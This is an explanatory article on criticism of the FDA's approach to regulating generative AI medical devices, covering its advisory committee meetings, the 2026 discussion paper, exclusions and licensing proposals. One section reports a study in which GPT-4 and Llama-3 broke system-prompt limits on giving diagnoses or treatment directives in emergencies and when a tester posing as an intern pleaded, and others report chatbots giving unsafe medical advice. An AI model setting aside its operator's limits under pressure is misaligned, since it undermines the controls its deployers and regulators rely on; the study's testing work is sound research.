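# Criticism of the FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee's approach to generative AI

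## The committee, its meetings on generative AI and the FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The Digital Health Advisory Committee is a panel of outside experts that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, on digital health technologies. It has met twice, in November 2024 and November 2025, both times to discuss generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use such models. Physicians, lawyers, companies and patient groups have criticised the agency's approach. They disagree mostly about three concepts in US device law: what a product is intended for, which products the law excludes, and how much assurance of safety and effectiveness a maker must provide.

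According to the FDA, the committee advises the agency's Commissioner on the benefits and risks of digital health products and on unintended consequences of FDA policy. It does not make rules. The Commissioner or a designee selects its nine core voting members, and temporary members join depending on the topic. The FDA writes the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Much of the criticism of the committee's approach is therefore criticism of the agency, for the questions it asked or for what it has done since. The FDA's page for the committee lists no third meeting, and the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) traces the August paper to the same two meetings.

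### The terms of device law

In US law, a device is a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, and software can be one. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for the committee's first meeting, defines intended use as a product's general purpose, judged by the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labelling. The agency can infer that intent from a company's claims, the product's design and how the company distributes it. Two apps that run on the same model could therefore differ in law if one company offers its app to treat depression and the other offers its app for practising a foreign language.

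Much health software goes unregulated. Congress excluded some of it from the definition of a medical device, including software for hospital administration and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. Other products meet the definition, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against them because the risk is low. Its briefing paper gives the example of health reminders for patients with chronic diseases. The agency concentrates on software whose failure could endanger a patient, such as a program that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment.

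The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices carry the least risk, and makers can generally sell them without premarket review, the agency's examination of a device before sale. For a Class II device, which carries moderate risk, a company usually files a 510(k), which compares the device with a similar one already legally on the market. If there is no similar device, the company can request a De Novo classification. Class III devices carry the highest risk and normally need full premarket approval. The legal standard for all three classes is a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, which the FDA applies more strictly as risk rises. Postmarket monitoring means checking a device's performance and harms once people are using it.

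Generative AI strains this scheme partly because many products are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from another company. The device maker may know little about the model's training data and may not control when the model changes, but it is still responsible for the finished device.

### The two meetings

The first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, covered all generative AI-enabled devices, defined by the FDA as those in which a generative model is integral to the output or function. The agency asked what information it should review before a device is sold, which new risks needed controls and how to monitor devices after sale. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), members wanted companies to describe a device's specific uses and care setting, whether a human is meant to stay in the loop, the data behind the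 device, the known ways it can fail and its underlying foundation model. They also wanted rates of hallucination (false content that can look authentic) alongside older measures such as sensitivity (how reliably a test detects disease) and specificity (how reliably it clears healthy people).

Members accepted that a company building on someone else's model might struggle to supply all this, and advised that a plan for postmarket monitoring would matter more in such cases. The summary does not record them telling the FDA to accept weaker evidence before sale in return. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions for companies, recounts in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that its speaker made that proposal during his five minutes at the public hearing.

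The committee observed that human-like output can lead users to rely too much on a device. It called a trained human in the loop essential, but said that training clinicians would not be enough by itself to make a device safe. It favoured automated monitoring for hallucinations and for drift, the gradual loss of fit between a model and the data it receives, as well as ways to return performance data to community hospitals. Responsibility was more contentious. The summary describes sharing it among manufacturers, health systems and clinicians, but the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported that members debated whether accountability was a matter for the FDA at all. Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, thought local governance probably mattered more than national governance.

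The second meeting, on 6 November 2025, dealt only with devices for psychiatric conditions. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, excluded widely available AI tools from the discussion at the outset, and the FDA built its questions around a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members saw a benefit in earlier and broader access to therapy, especially in rural areas. They also wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient before prescribing, a plan in case symptoms worsened, and a clear statement that the software is not a human therapist.

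The signed minutes, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), record that members grew more concerned as the FDA's questions turned to software with less clinician involvement. For people with a diagnosis, members would consider over-the-counter sale only for mild depression. They considered software that diagnosed and treated people by itself substantially riskier, and software that did so for several conditions the riskiest. For children and adolescents, they wanted much stronger evidence.

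Neither summary records a vote, and the advice in both is mostly about what to measure or disclose, with no thresholds. One recommendation from 2025 was more definite. After Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, described the six levels of autonomy that engineers use for self-driving cars, the committee agreed that an important first step would be a common vocabulary for a device's autonomy and impact. The FDA's discussion paper, nine months later, has a grid with nearly the same two dimensions.

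### The August 2026 discussion paper

The paper appeared on 18 August 2026 and has 30 pages, including 26 questions for the public. The FDA presented it as serving the Trump administration's aim of bringing medical products to market faster with AI. It is not guidance, which the agency normally uses to explain how it reads the law. On its page for the *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA states that it is proposing no policy change and does not address whether the paper's ideas fit its existing legal authority or need new powers from Congress. Adrienne Lenz, a regulatory expert, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), on a law firm's blog, that the premarket ideas appear to fit existing processes, while the postmarket ones may require new authority.

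The grid scores each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. Its levels are information that points to no particular action, such as a cardiovascular risk score, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. In the FDA's examples, as reported by Innolitics, recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only supplies information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make directive advice less directive, and a function for patients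 may rank higher than one for clinicians because patients cannot check the output.

The consequences of a product's position on the grid are much less clear. Covington points out that the FDA does not explain whether a given function is a device, how much evidence each region would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. A company could be confident of its product's position and still not know which route to market applies.

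The FDA is considering competency-based assessment for premarket review, modelled on how doctors qualify. A generative device has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, just as no exam covers every case a doctor might meet. The first stage would be benchmarking, or non-clinical testing of the finished device rather than the foundation model alone. The FDA lists ten elements to choose from, including recognising an emergency, staying within scope when a user tries to push the device out of it, calculating doses by weight, and handling different dialects. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a health law firm's account, adds that companies would set the scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks in advance.

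Clinical confirmation would come second, because good benchmark results may not carry over to real use. The FDA describes five methods in rising order of rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data;
- "shadow" deployment, in which the device works alongside normal care but its outputs stay hidden from it;
- sessions with actors trained to play patients;
- clinicians' judgement of real cases;
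- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, the standard of comparison might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a median clinician in practice. Lenz regards most of this as familiar verification and validation work under new names.

Most importantly, the FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on postmarket monitoring. This monitoring could consist of repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. Lenz says the agency has suggested this tradeoff in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it.

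The FDA also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and its known failures in health care, and device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the idea resembles existing practice with drugs, where the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA its recipe without showing the drug company. Model developers have little reason to volunteer, however, and the FDA asks what would make the scheme useful. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency also asks how device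 makers should detect changes in a third party's model, and whether software that carries out several steps by itself needs extra oversight.

The FDA may not give binding answers for some time. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021 but issued key guidance only years later, and that policy emerged from individual decisions in the meantime. However, AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

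### What the FDA has authorised

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them was a generative AI-enabled device. In December 2025, however, the agency had cleared an app from the company UpDoc that talks patients with diabetes through insulin adjustments. The law firm Steptoe's commentary *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose under the doctor's plan. The app probably falls outside the FDA's definition of a generative AI-enabled device, as the agency may not regard the language model as integral to the app's medical function. One could argue that it is integral, since patients use the app by talking to it.

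A later clearance is probably not another exception. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reported on 18 September that the agency had cleared software derived from a foundation model. The software detects and locates abnormalities, and Hall does not describe it as generative.

Patients may use generative AI devices before the FDA has authorised them. A pilot programme called TEMPO exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

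### Who comments, and with what interest

The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments by the autumn of 2026, and their advice differed widely (RAPS, *GenAI*). The commenters included patients, health care providers and device firms (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Trade associations speak for companies that pay for premarket evidence and lose sales while they wait. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, argued after the first meeting that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the grid in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that a badly calibrated framework could discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device makers, foundation model developers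 and health systems, who may want quite different things when an output harms someone.

Law firms and consultancies have written many of the most detailed public accounts of the paper. Because these firms advise manufacturers, their accounts are more useful for learning what the FDA wrote than as neutral judgments of how much regulation there should be. Covington's alert is labeled "Attorney Advertising". Innolitics, which sells help with preparing evidence for use both before and after sale, openly wants evidence to shift from before sale to after it.

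Medical societies represent the people who would use these devices and might be blamed for their errors. The American College of Radiology disagreed with AdvaMed and told the FDA that its review pathways needed updating. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups were lobbying the agency in October 2026 to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. Therapists' associations have a further stake because a therapy chatbot could compete with their members.

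Patient and consumer advocates, such as Generation Patient and Public Citizen, mostly press for stricter evidence requirements and wider oversight. They have no device to sell, though the patients they speak for would also suffer if review delayed a useful one. Academics' interests are harder to classify. Some study the harms of chatbots, while Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who warned the committee in 2025 against rigid prescription-only rules, leads the team that built the therapy chatbot Therabot.

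These positions predate the discussion paper. When the FDA earlier asked how to monitor AI devices in real-world use, it received more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive found that patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should do the reporting, and device companies asked the agency to keep to its existing frameworks.

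## Intended use: does device law fit a general-purpose language model?

### The argument that it does not fit

Critics of the FDA's approach often argue that device law suits a narrower kind of product than a language model. Reviewers test a device against its stated use, judge it from a sample of its inputs and outputs, and make a decision that covers the version the company tested. A language model accepts almost any request, may answer the same request differently each time, and can change when its supplier updates it, so these critics conclude that reviewers cannot be confident about what they are authorising. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the FDA has used its framework mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, and that models able to work across many fields strain it.

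Language models have no fixed use, but the products companies build on them can have one. In its 2024 briefing paper, the FDA describes an app that looks up whether a herb and a drug interact. The agency generally does not enforce device rules against such an app. If a company rebuilt it on a generative model, the app might also recommend a different combination as treatment, which is a device function nobody planned. Similarly, a program that summarises a consultation might add a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned.

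The FDA says, though, that the bounds of the intended use become hard to confirm when the maker has not controlled the model sufficiently. A company can restrict the topics, filter the outputs or, as in UpDoc's insulin app, leave the dose to a fixed algorithm. Device law then fits fairly well, but the product loses much of the generality that made a language model attractive. The argument that device law fits poorly is much stronger for a product that a company offers for diagnosis across all of medicine.

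Two complaints concern software that can do more than its maker says it is for. Armoundas and Singh (2026), in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, point out that a disclaimer does not decide whether software is a device, because claims and functions also count. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* raises the opposite concern, that the FDA may treat analytically capable tools as devices whatever their intended use.

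On sampling, the FDA largely agrees with its critics. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's admission in its discussion paper that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". No regulator tests every possible input to any device, so the harder problem is defining a representative sample. The maker of a chest X-ray program can collect X-rays from typical hospitals, but a chatbot maker has to guess what patients will type, and a slight rewording can change the answer. The FDA suggested in 2024 that limiting inputs and outputs, or confining a foundation model to one topic, could keep existing quantitative tests usable.

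Variable answers are a smaller problem. A maker can run each test case many times and report how often the answer is wrong. According to Innolitics, the FDA's possible benchmarks include repeated runs and paraphrased questions. Scoring becomes harder, though, because two differently worded answers may both be right and someone has to judge them.

The argument is strongest when it concerns changes to the model. Manufacturers that use off-the-shelf software already give up control of its life cycle, and with a foundation model they give up more. Hall Render notes that the model may determine which requests the product refuses and how it formats its answers. The FDA lets companies get agreement to future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, but the plan has to describe the changes, and a device maker may not know what its supplier will change next. Lenz identifies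 a related problem in the FDA's quality rules. After a device is released, the rules require new verification when its design changes, but a generative device's performance might drift without a design change.

The comparison with an earlier device that a 510(k) requires is also difficult. The FDA thinks a generative version of an older product would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, even if the intended use were the same. Armoundas and Singh go further and argue that drifting data make it impossible to establish equivalence with an earlier device. This seems too strong, because the data that reach conventional AI devices drift too, and the FDA has authorised many of those. The De Novo route also remains open, so a failed comparison delays a product and adds expense but does not keep it off the market.

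Overall, the legal categories for devices fit generative AI better than the methods for testing and monitoring them do. The FDA says in its briefing paper that the definition of "device" and the three risk classes are straightforward to apply to generative AI. It is harder to test products with broad uses and to keep track of models that someone else controls.

### A worked example: a triage app and a model update

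Suppose a company uses another company's foundation model to build an app that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department. The app is probably a device because it gives patients specific advice about their condition. The model probably isn't, because its supplier offers it for general use. If so, the app's maker has to show the FDA that the app is safe and effective, but the model's supplier doesn't have to submit any evidence.

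Before sale, the maker tests the finished app, including its prompts and safety filters. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, 100 are emergencies. The app misses 2 of them and unnecessarily sends 90 of the other 900 patients to an emergency department. The supplier then updates the model, and the maker repeats the test. The app misses 1 emergency but sends 270 patients unnecessarily. Chance could easily explain the drop in missed emergencies, but not the tripling of unnecessary visits. A maker that had set a pass mark only for missed emergencies would have judged the update a success, even though the FDA also treats over-escalation as a harm because it leads to unnecessary care and anxiety and may erode trust.

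All this assumes the maker knows about the update. Hall Render advises companies to check whether their contracts give them notice of updates, control over versions and the right to audit. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change.

The FDA has not decided whether the maker would then need its permission. Arnold & Porter report that the options range from documenting the change in the maker's quality system to obtaining FDA authorisation before implementing it. Under the stricter option, the maker would have to delay the change until the FDA authorised it, which may be impossible if the supplier withdraws the old version. Armoundas and Singh list returning to the previous version among the safeguards for high-risk uses, and this would also depend on the supplier.

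The voluntary file on the foundation model would help with only some of these tasks:

| Question | Who has to answer it | What the file could add |
|---|---|---|
| What is the app for, and what counts as a pass? | The app's maker | Nothing |
| Does the finished app triage patients safely? | The app's maker | The model's known failures and health benchmark results, but no proof about the app |
| How did the supplier build and train the model? | The app's maker, as far as it can find out | The supplier's confidential account, for FDA reviewers |
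| Has the model changed? | The app's maker, through its contract or repeated tests | Perhaps a commitment to announce updates |
| Is the app still safe after the update? | The app's maker, by repeating its tests | Information about the new version, if the supplier revises the file |

Because the file is confidential, the maker could refer to it without reading it. This protects trade secrets and saves the supplier from answering the same questions for every customer. But the maker has to fix the updated app, and might not understand why it had become so cautious even if FDA reviewers did.

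Suppliers have little reason to file, but Innolitics thinks disclosure could help them win device makers as customers. This is more plausible for a supplier that specialises in health care than for one that sells to every industry.

### AdvaMed and the American College of Radiology

After the committee's first meeting, AdvaMed's medical imaging division told the FDA that its framework was "likely sufficiently robust" for generative AI. Al-Faruque reported that the division considered new powers unnecessary, and possibly harmful to progress, before anyone had established whether the framework had gaps. The division argued that the FDA already oversees devices before and after sale, judges them by intended use and risk, and requires makers to show how they control variable output. It also opposed using outside quality assurance laboratories, which it thought might duplicate the FDA's work and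 misjudge products because they lacked context.

The American College of Radiology thought premarket evaluation needed significant adaptation. It asked for draft guidance on foundation models, with oversight tiered by risk. It also wanted minimum requirements for the diversity of training data, standard tests across clinical scenarios, and validation at individual sites. It said wider statutory powers "may be necessary".

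Both groups hedged, and they disagree mainly about whether evidence of a regulatory gap must come first. AdvaMed wants that evidence before any new rules, but it is hard to produce while the FDA, by its own count, has authorised no generative AI-enabled device. The College would have the FDA adapt its methods without waiting for the evidence. Both also have an interest in the outcome, since AdvaMed's members would have to meet any new requirements, and the College's own programmes are among the existing registries and monitoring programmes it recommended the FDA use.

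The discussion paper supports the College on methods, since the FDA now concedes that its usual sampling may not work. It is less clear whether the agency needs new powers. The triage app suggests one possible gap, because the FDA can hold the app's maker responsible but proposes to rely on the model's supplier to volunteer information about it. AdvaMed could reply that the FDA can refuse any app whose maker knows too little about the model, which would put pressure on suppliers through their customers if suppliers cared enough about those customers.

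In a submission to the White House's science and technology office, AdvaMed (2025) again asked for regulatory reform, calling for clear and consistent frameworks across federal agencies. An agency could meet much of this request for coordination without new powers.

Armoundas and Singh take a position between the two groups. They think generative AI requires a new framework, but they expect the FDA's existing practice of overseeing a device throughout its life to remain central to it. Companies would agree in advance on pass marks for updates, keep auditable logs, and test a device at each site with that site's data. They also want separate plans for changes in the product and changes in its use. The triage app's model could stay the same while patients gradually began asking it which drugs to take, and a plan for software updates alone would not cover that change.

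### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bressman and colleagues propose to license clinical AI much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to Penn LDI, the health policy institute where Bressman is a fellow, a system would first pass the equivalent of national board examinations, then work under supervision at accredited "implementation centers", as a doctor does in residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow. Every year the developer would run updated benchmarks and report clinical performance. A board could order changes to the system, put it on probation or revoke its licence.

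Ideally a new federal board would run the scheme. The FDA could keep its premarket role, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states, while state medical boards handled discipline. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable when a system held a restricted licence or performed higher-risk functions, and developers would become liable as systems became more autonomous.

Licensing would keep the idea of intended use, since a list of permitted functions, patients and levels of autonomy is much like a detailed statement of intended use. The larger differences are that permission would be provisional and that hospitals and boards would share supervision. In Medscape's *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), Bressman says that stronger oversight after release is perhaps the most important thing, and that it is "not the strength of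 the FDA".

In an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcome the idea as "a clever thought experiment". They think existing frameworks can handle many single-purpose tools. They expect that, even with licensing, a central regulator would have to assess a model's potential for harm before anyone used it. They also consider liability unresolved and doubt that licensing bodies could easily acquire the necessary AI expertise.

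The FDA has borrowed the examination and a form of supervised practice from the proposal for its competency-based assessment, which would be part of device review. But it proposes no licensing board and no new division of liability. Its discussion paper also cites a second licensing proposal, published in JAMA in 2026 by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel.

Licensing could also be looser than device review. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would create a state board for autonomous clinical AI. The board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule restricting what AI may do or limiting market entry. Whether licensing protects patients would depend heavily on who sat on the board and how they voted.

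### Objections to testing for competence

Examinations for doctors work partly because a person who passes can usually do related things too. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told Medscape that this does not hold for AI. A model may do very well on one test and fail badly on another, so regulators need tests designed for AI and cannot simply adapt medical board examinations. The FDA's plan partly meets this need with benchmarks for resisting manipulation and staying within scope, followed by clinical confirmation.

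As early as 2024, some committee members questioned the value of benchmarking models that continuously change and thought that evaluation by experts or by other models might be better, according to Jones Day's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total Product Lifecycle Considerations*. Repeating the benchmarks would address part of this concern if the maker knew when to repeat them.

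The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the notion of competence itself. It wants the FDA to test specific tasks within the device's intended use, such as gathering relevant information, recognising when a patient needs urgent care and responding as new information emerges. Evaluators would report where the system is and isn't reliable, without implying that it has general or human-like competence. The two approaches may be close in practice, because the FDA would choose benchmarks for each device according to its intended use and risk. The Chamber's wording is still safer, because a patient who hears that an app has passed a competency assessment "like a doctor" may trust it with questions that nobody tested.

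Lenz raises a more basic problem. Pass marks should follow from design inputs, the written requirements a product has to meet. The maker of an infusion pump can require a flow rate within a certain tolerance. It is much less obvious what the maker of the triage app should write. "Recognise a heart attack" leaves open how many ways of describing chest pain the app must recognise, and how many needless emergency visits are acceptable in return. The FDA discusses acceptance criteria but does not explain how to write these requirements for a device with varied outputs. Lenz thinks this question arguably comes before any discussion of risk or assessment. The FDA suggests comparison with a median clinician, which would supply a reference point but not a tolerance. The Chamber's lists of tasks could be a starting point for writing the requirements.

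Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and expect confusion among regulators. The FDA has generally left the practice of medicine to the states, which license doctors. According to Jones Day, a proposal at the 2024 meeting to ban off-label use of generative AI drew the objection that the FDA would be overstepping into medical practice.

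The objection seems weak when applied to the product, because software that a company sells to diagnose disease meets the definition of a device no matter how closely its work resembles a doctor's. The objection is stronger against any attempt by the FDA to decide how clinicians supervise the software or who is responsible for its advice. The licensing proposal leaves those decisions largely to other bodies.

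State authorities do not necessarily agree about this either. Utah is running a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic prescribes medication autonomously. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), signed by 11 organisations, notes that the state's AI office is continuing the pilot although Utah's medical licensing board has called for its suspension. Bressman also opposes the state's approach, calling it "a flawed regulatory playbook" in the subtitle of *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026).

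## Exclusions: clinical decision support, wellness products and consumer chatbots

The FDA's testing and monitoring methods matter only for products it reviews, and many health chatbots never undergo review. A chatbot for doctors may qualify for the clinical decision support exclusion. An app for stress or sleep may count as a general wellness product. A general-purpose chatbot may avoid review because its developer makes no medical claims. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its policies on decision support and wellness products, but neither revision mentions chatbots.

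### Software that advises professionals

Congress created the decision support exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exclusion, sets out the four statutory criteria. Software is exempt only if its maker intends all of the following:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
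- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or more generally;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The clinical decision support exclusion does not cover software for patients. The FDA says software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A therapy chatbot for the public therefore cannot qualify for the exclusion, however well it explains its advice.

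A chatbot for doctors might still fail the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that makers describe the data behind the software, how they validated it and what is known or unknown about the particular patient. In one of the agency's examples, a program that ranks depression treatments for a clinician is a device because it neither provides the full studies nor identifies those that best match the patient. A language model can cite sources, which helps a doctor judge whether its answer is defensible but doesn't necessarily show how the model reached it. Software for urgent decisions also fails because the doctor has too little time to check it.

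The main change in 2026 concerned software that gives a single recommendation, which the FDA treated as a device under its 2022 guidance. The FDA still considers such software a device, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exclusion. A program may now recommend one antibiotic to a doctor, or estimate a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. The FDA still intends to oversee software that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours.

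Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary by two lawyers, point out that developers gain as much from the FDA's leniency as from a wider exclusion, but that the agency can withdraw it. They cannot tell how far into the future a prediction must extend to avoid review. They find it unusual that the agency revised both policies without seeking public comment, and they ask whether it to some extent put innovation before patient safety. The National Law Review notes that the FDA defended some of the stricter positions only a year earlier, when it denied a petition about the 2022 guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is calmer and does not regard the revision as a fundamental deregulatory shift.

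Another article in the National Law Review criticizes the FDA for not explaining how it will judge that only one option is appropriate. This could matter a great deal for language models, because the FDA's leniency covers a single diagnosis only when the alternatives are highly improbable. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) describes an April 2026 test of 21 leading models on 29 patient cases. The models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate list of alternatives more than 80% of the time.

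### Wellness products

Healthy-lifestyle software loses its statutory exclusion once it relates to disease. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), low-risk software that links a healthy lifestyle to reducing the risk or impact of a chronic condition is then subject to the FDA's discretion.

How the FDA treats an app can therefore depend on how the company words its claims. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a company may claim that an app helps people manage stress, or even that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". It may not claim that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder.

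The 2026 revision was mostly about wearables. The FDA told companies in a presentation that it had revised the policy to clarify how products that use non-invasive sensing, such as a wristband that estimates blood pressure, could count as wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger expect the revision to let many more products reach the market without review. Physicians quoted in *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026) were less concerned. Thomas Kingsley thought the revision mostly brought the written policy into line with existing practice, and Jorge Nieva saw no need for federal regulation of apps that help people relax or sleep.

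A relaxation app could still lose its wellness status because of what it does. The FDA states that a product does not qualify if its user interface or functionality includes treatment guidance or references to specific diseases. However, that statement appears in a passage about sensors, and the agency permits some references to disease elsewhere, so it is unclear how the rule applies to conversations with an app.

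The product must also be low risk. The FDA asks whether it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. A chatbot that can encourage self-harm is arguably such a technology, but the agency's examples are all physical, such as lasers, sunlamps and electrical stimulation of the brain, and offer little help in judging the risks of a conversation.

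### Chatbots sold without a medical claim

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can use people's medical records to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI states that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer does not by itself determine the product's intended use, because the maker's knowledge of how customers use a product is also evidence. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbot about their health. Martin and Peile conclude that if the company doesn't prevent them from seeking a diagnosis, diagnosis is part of the intended use.

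This conclusion goes rather far, because a company can know that customers use a product in a certain way without offering it for that purpose. By the same reasoning, an ordinary search engine might count as a medical device. The argument is more persuasive for a product that has "Health" in its name and reads medical records than for a general-purpose chatbot.

Some chatbots reach the public without review even though their makers present them as medical. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined an app with an estimated 5 million downloads whose "AI Doctor" ran on GPT-4. When a tester described chest pain that worsened on the stairs, the chatbot recommended making an appointment with a cardiologist, although the symptoms called for immediate care. Told of chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight,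 it suggested jet lag and missed a possible blood clot in the lungs. Freyer and colleagues consider the app a device because of its claimed medical purpose, yet it had no approval in the US or the EU. Narrower exclusions would not solve this problem because the app already falls under the law, which regulators and app stores would have to enforce.

### Can instructions keep a model within the exclusion?

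A company might try to stay outside device law by telling its model what kind of advice to avoid. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this with 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation. Their instructions allowed it to support a health professional's judgement, but not to replace that judgement or issue a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

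The researchers then asked for advice about preventive care, and after that about an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). Finally, they posed as an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded with the model. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request. They repeated the procedure with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from the FDA's guidance. The table shows the share of final answers that amounted to device-like advice.

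| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The FDA's examples made no overall difference in emergencies. GPT-4 broke its instructions every time, even before the intern's plea, which was meant to trick it into doing so. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. This is hard to reconcile with the answers they selected, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, though aspirin treats neither.

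The study does not establish that either model was legally a device, because that depends on intended use and the researchers assessed only the output. They acknowledge this, and that other prompting methods might have worked better. A company could also add a separate filter or restrict the topics. The FDA has since relaxed the guidance the researchers used, but this would probably not change the results for emergencies, which the agency still treats as grounds for oversight.

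The models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The April 2026 test of 21 models used newer ones but measured diagnostic skill, not whether the models stayed within legal limits. A randomised study of 1,298 people, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), didn't measure compliance either. It used older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) to test whether unreviewed chatbots benefit the public. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people with a chatbot identified relevant conditions in about a third of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44%, no better than people using other resources, such as an internet search.

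### What the 2025 meeting set aside

Critics object that the committee's 2025 meeting excluded widely available AI tools, which were the products people were actually using. The FDA Law Blog notes that none of the more than 1,200 AI devices the FDA had authorised by then was for mental health. Outside research studies, people who used a generative chatbot for therapy were therefore using a product the FDA had not authorised for that purpose.

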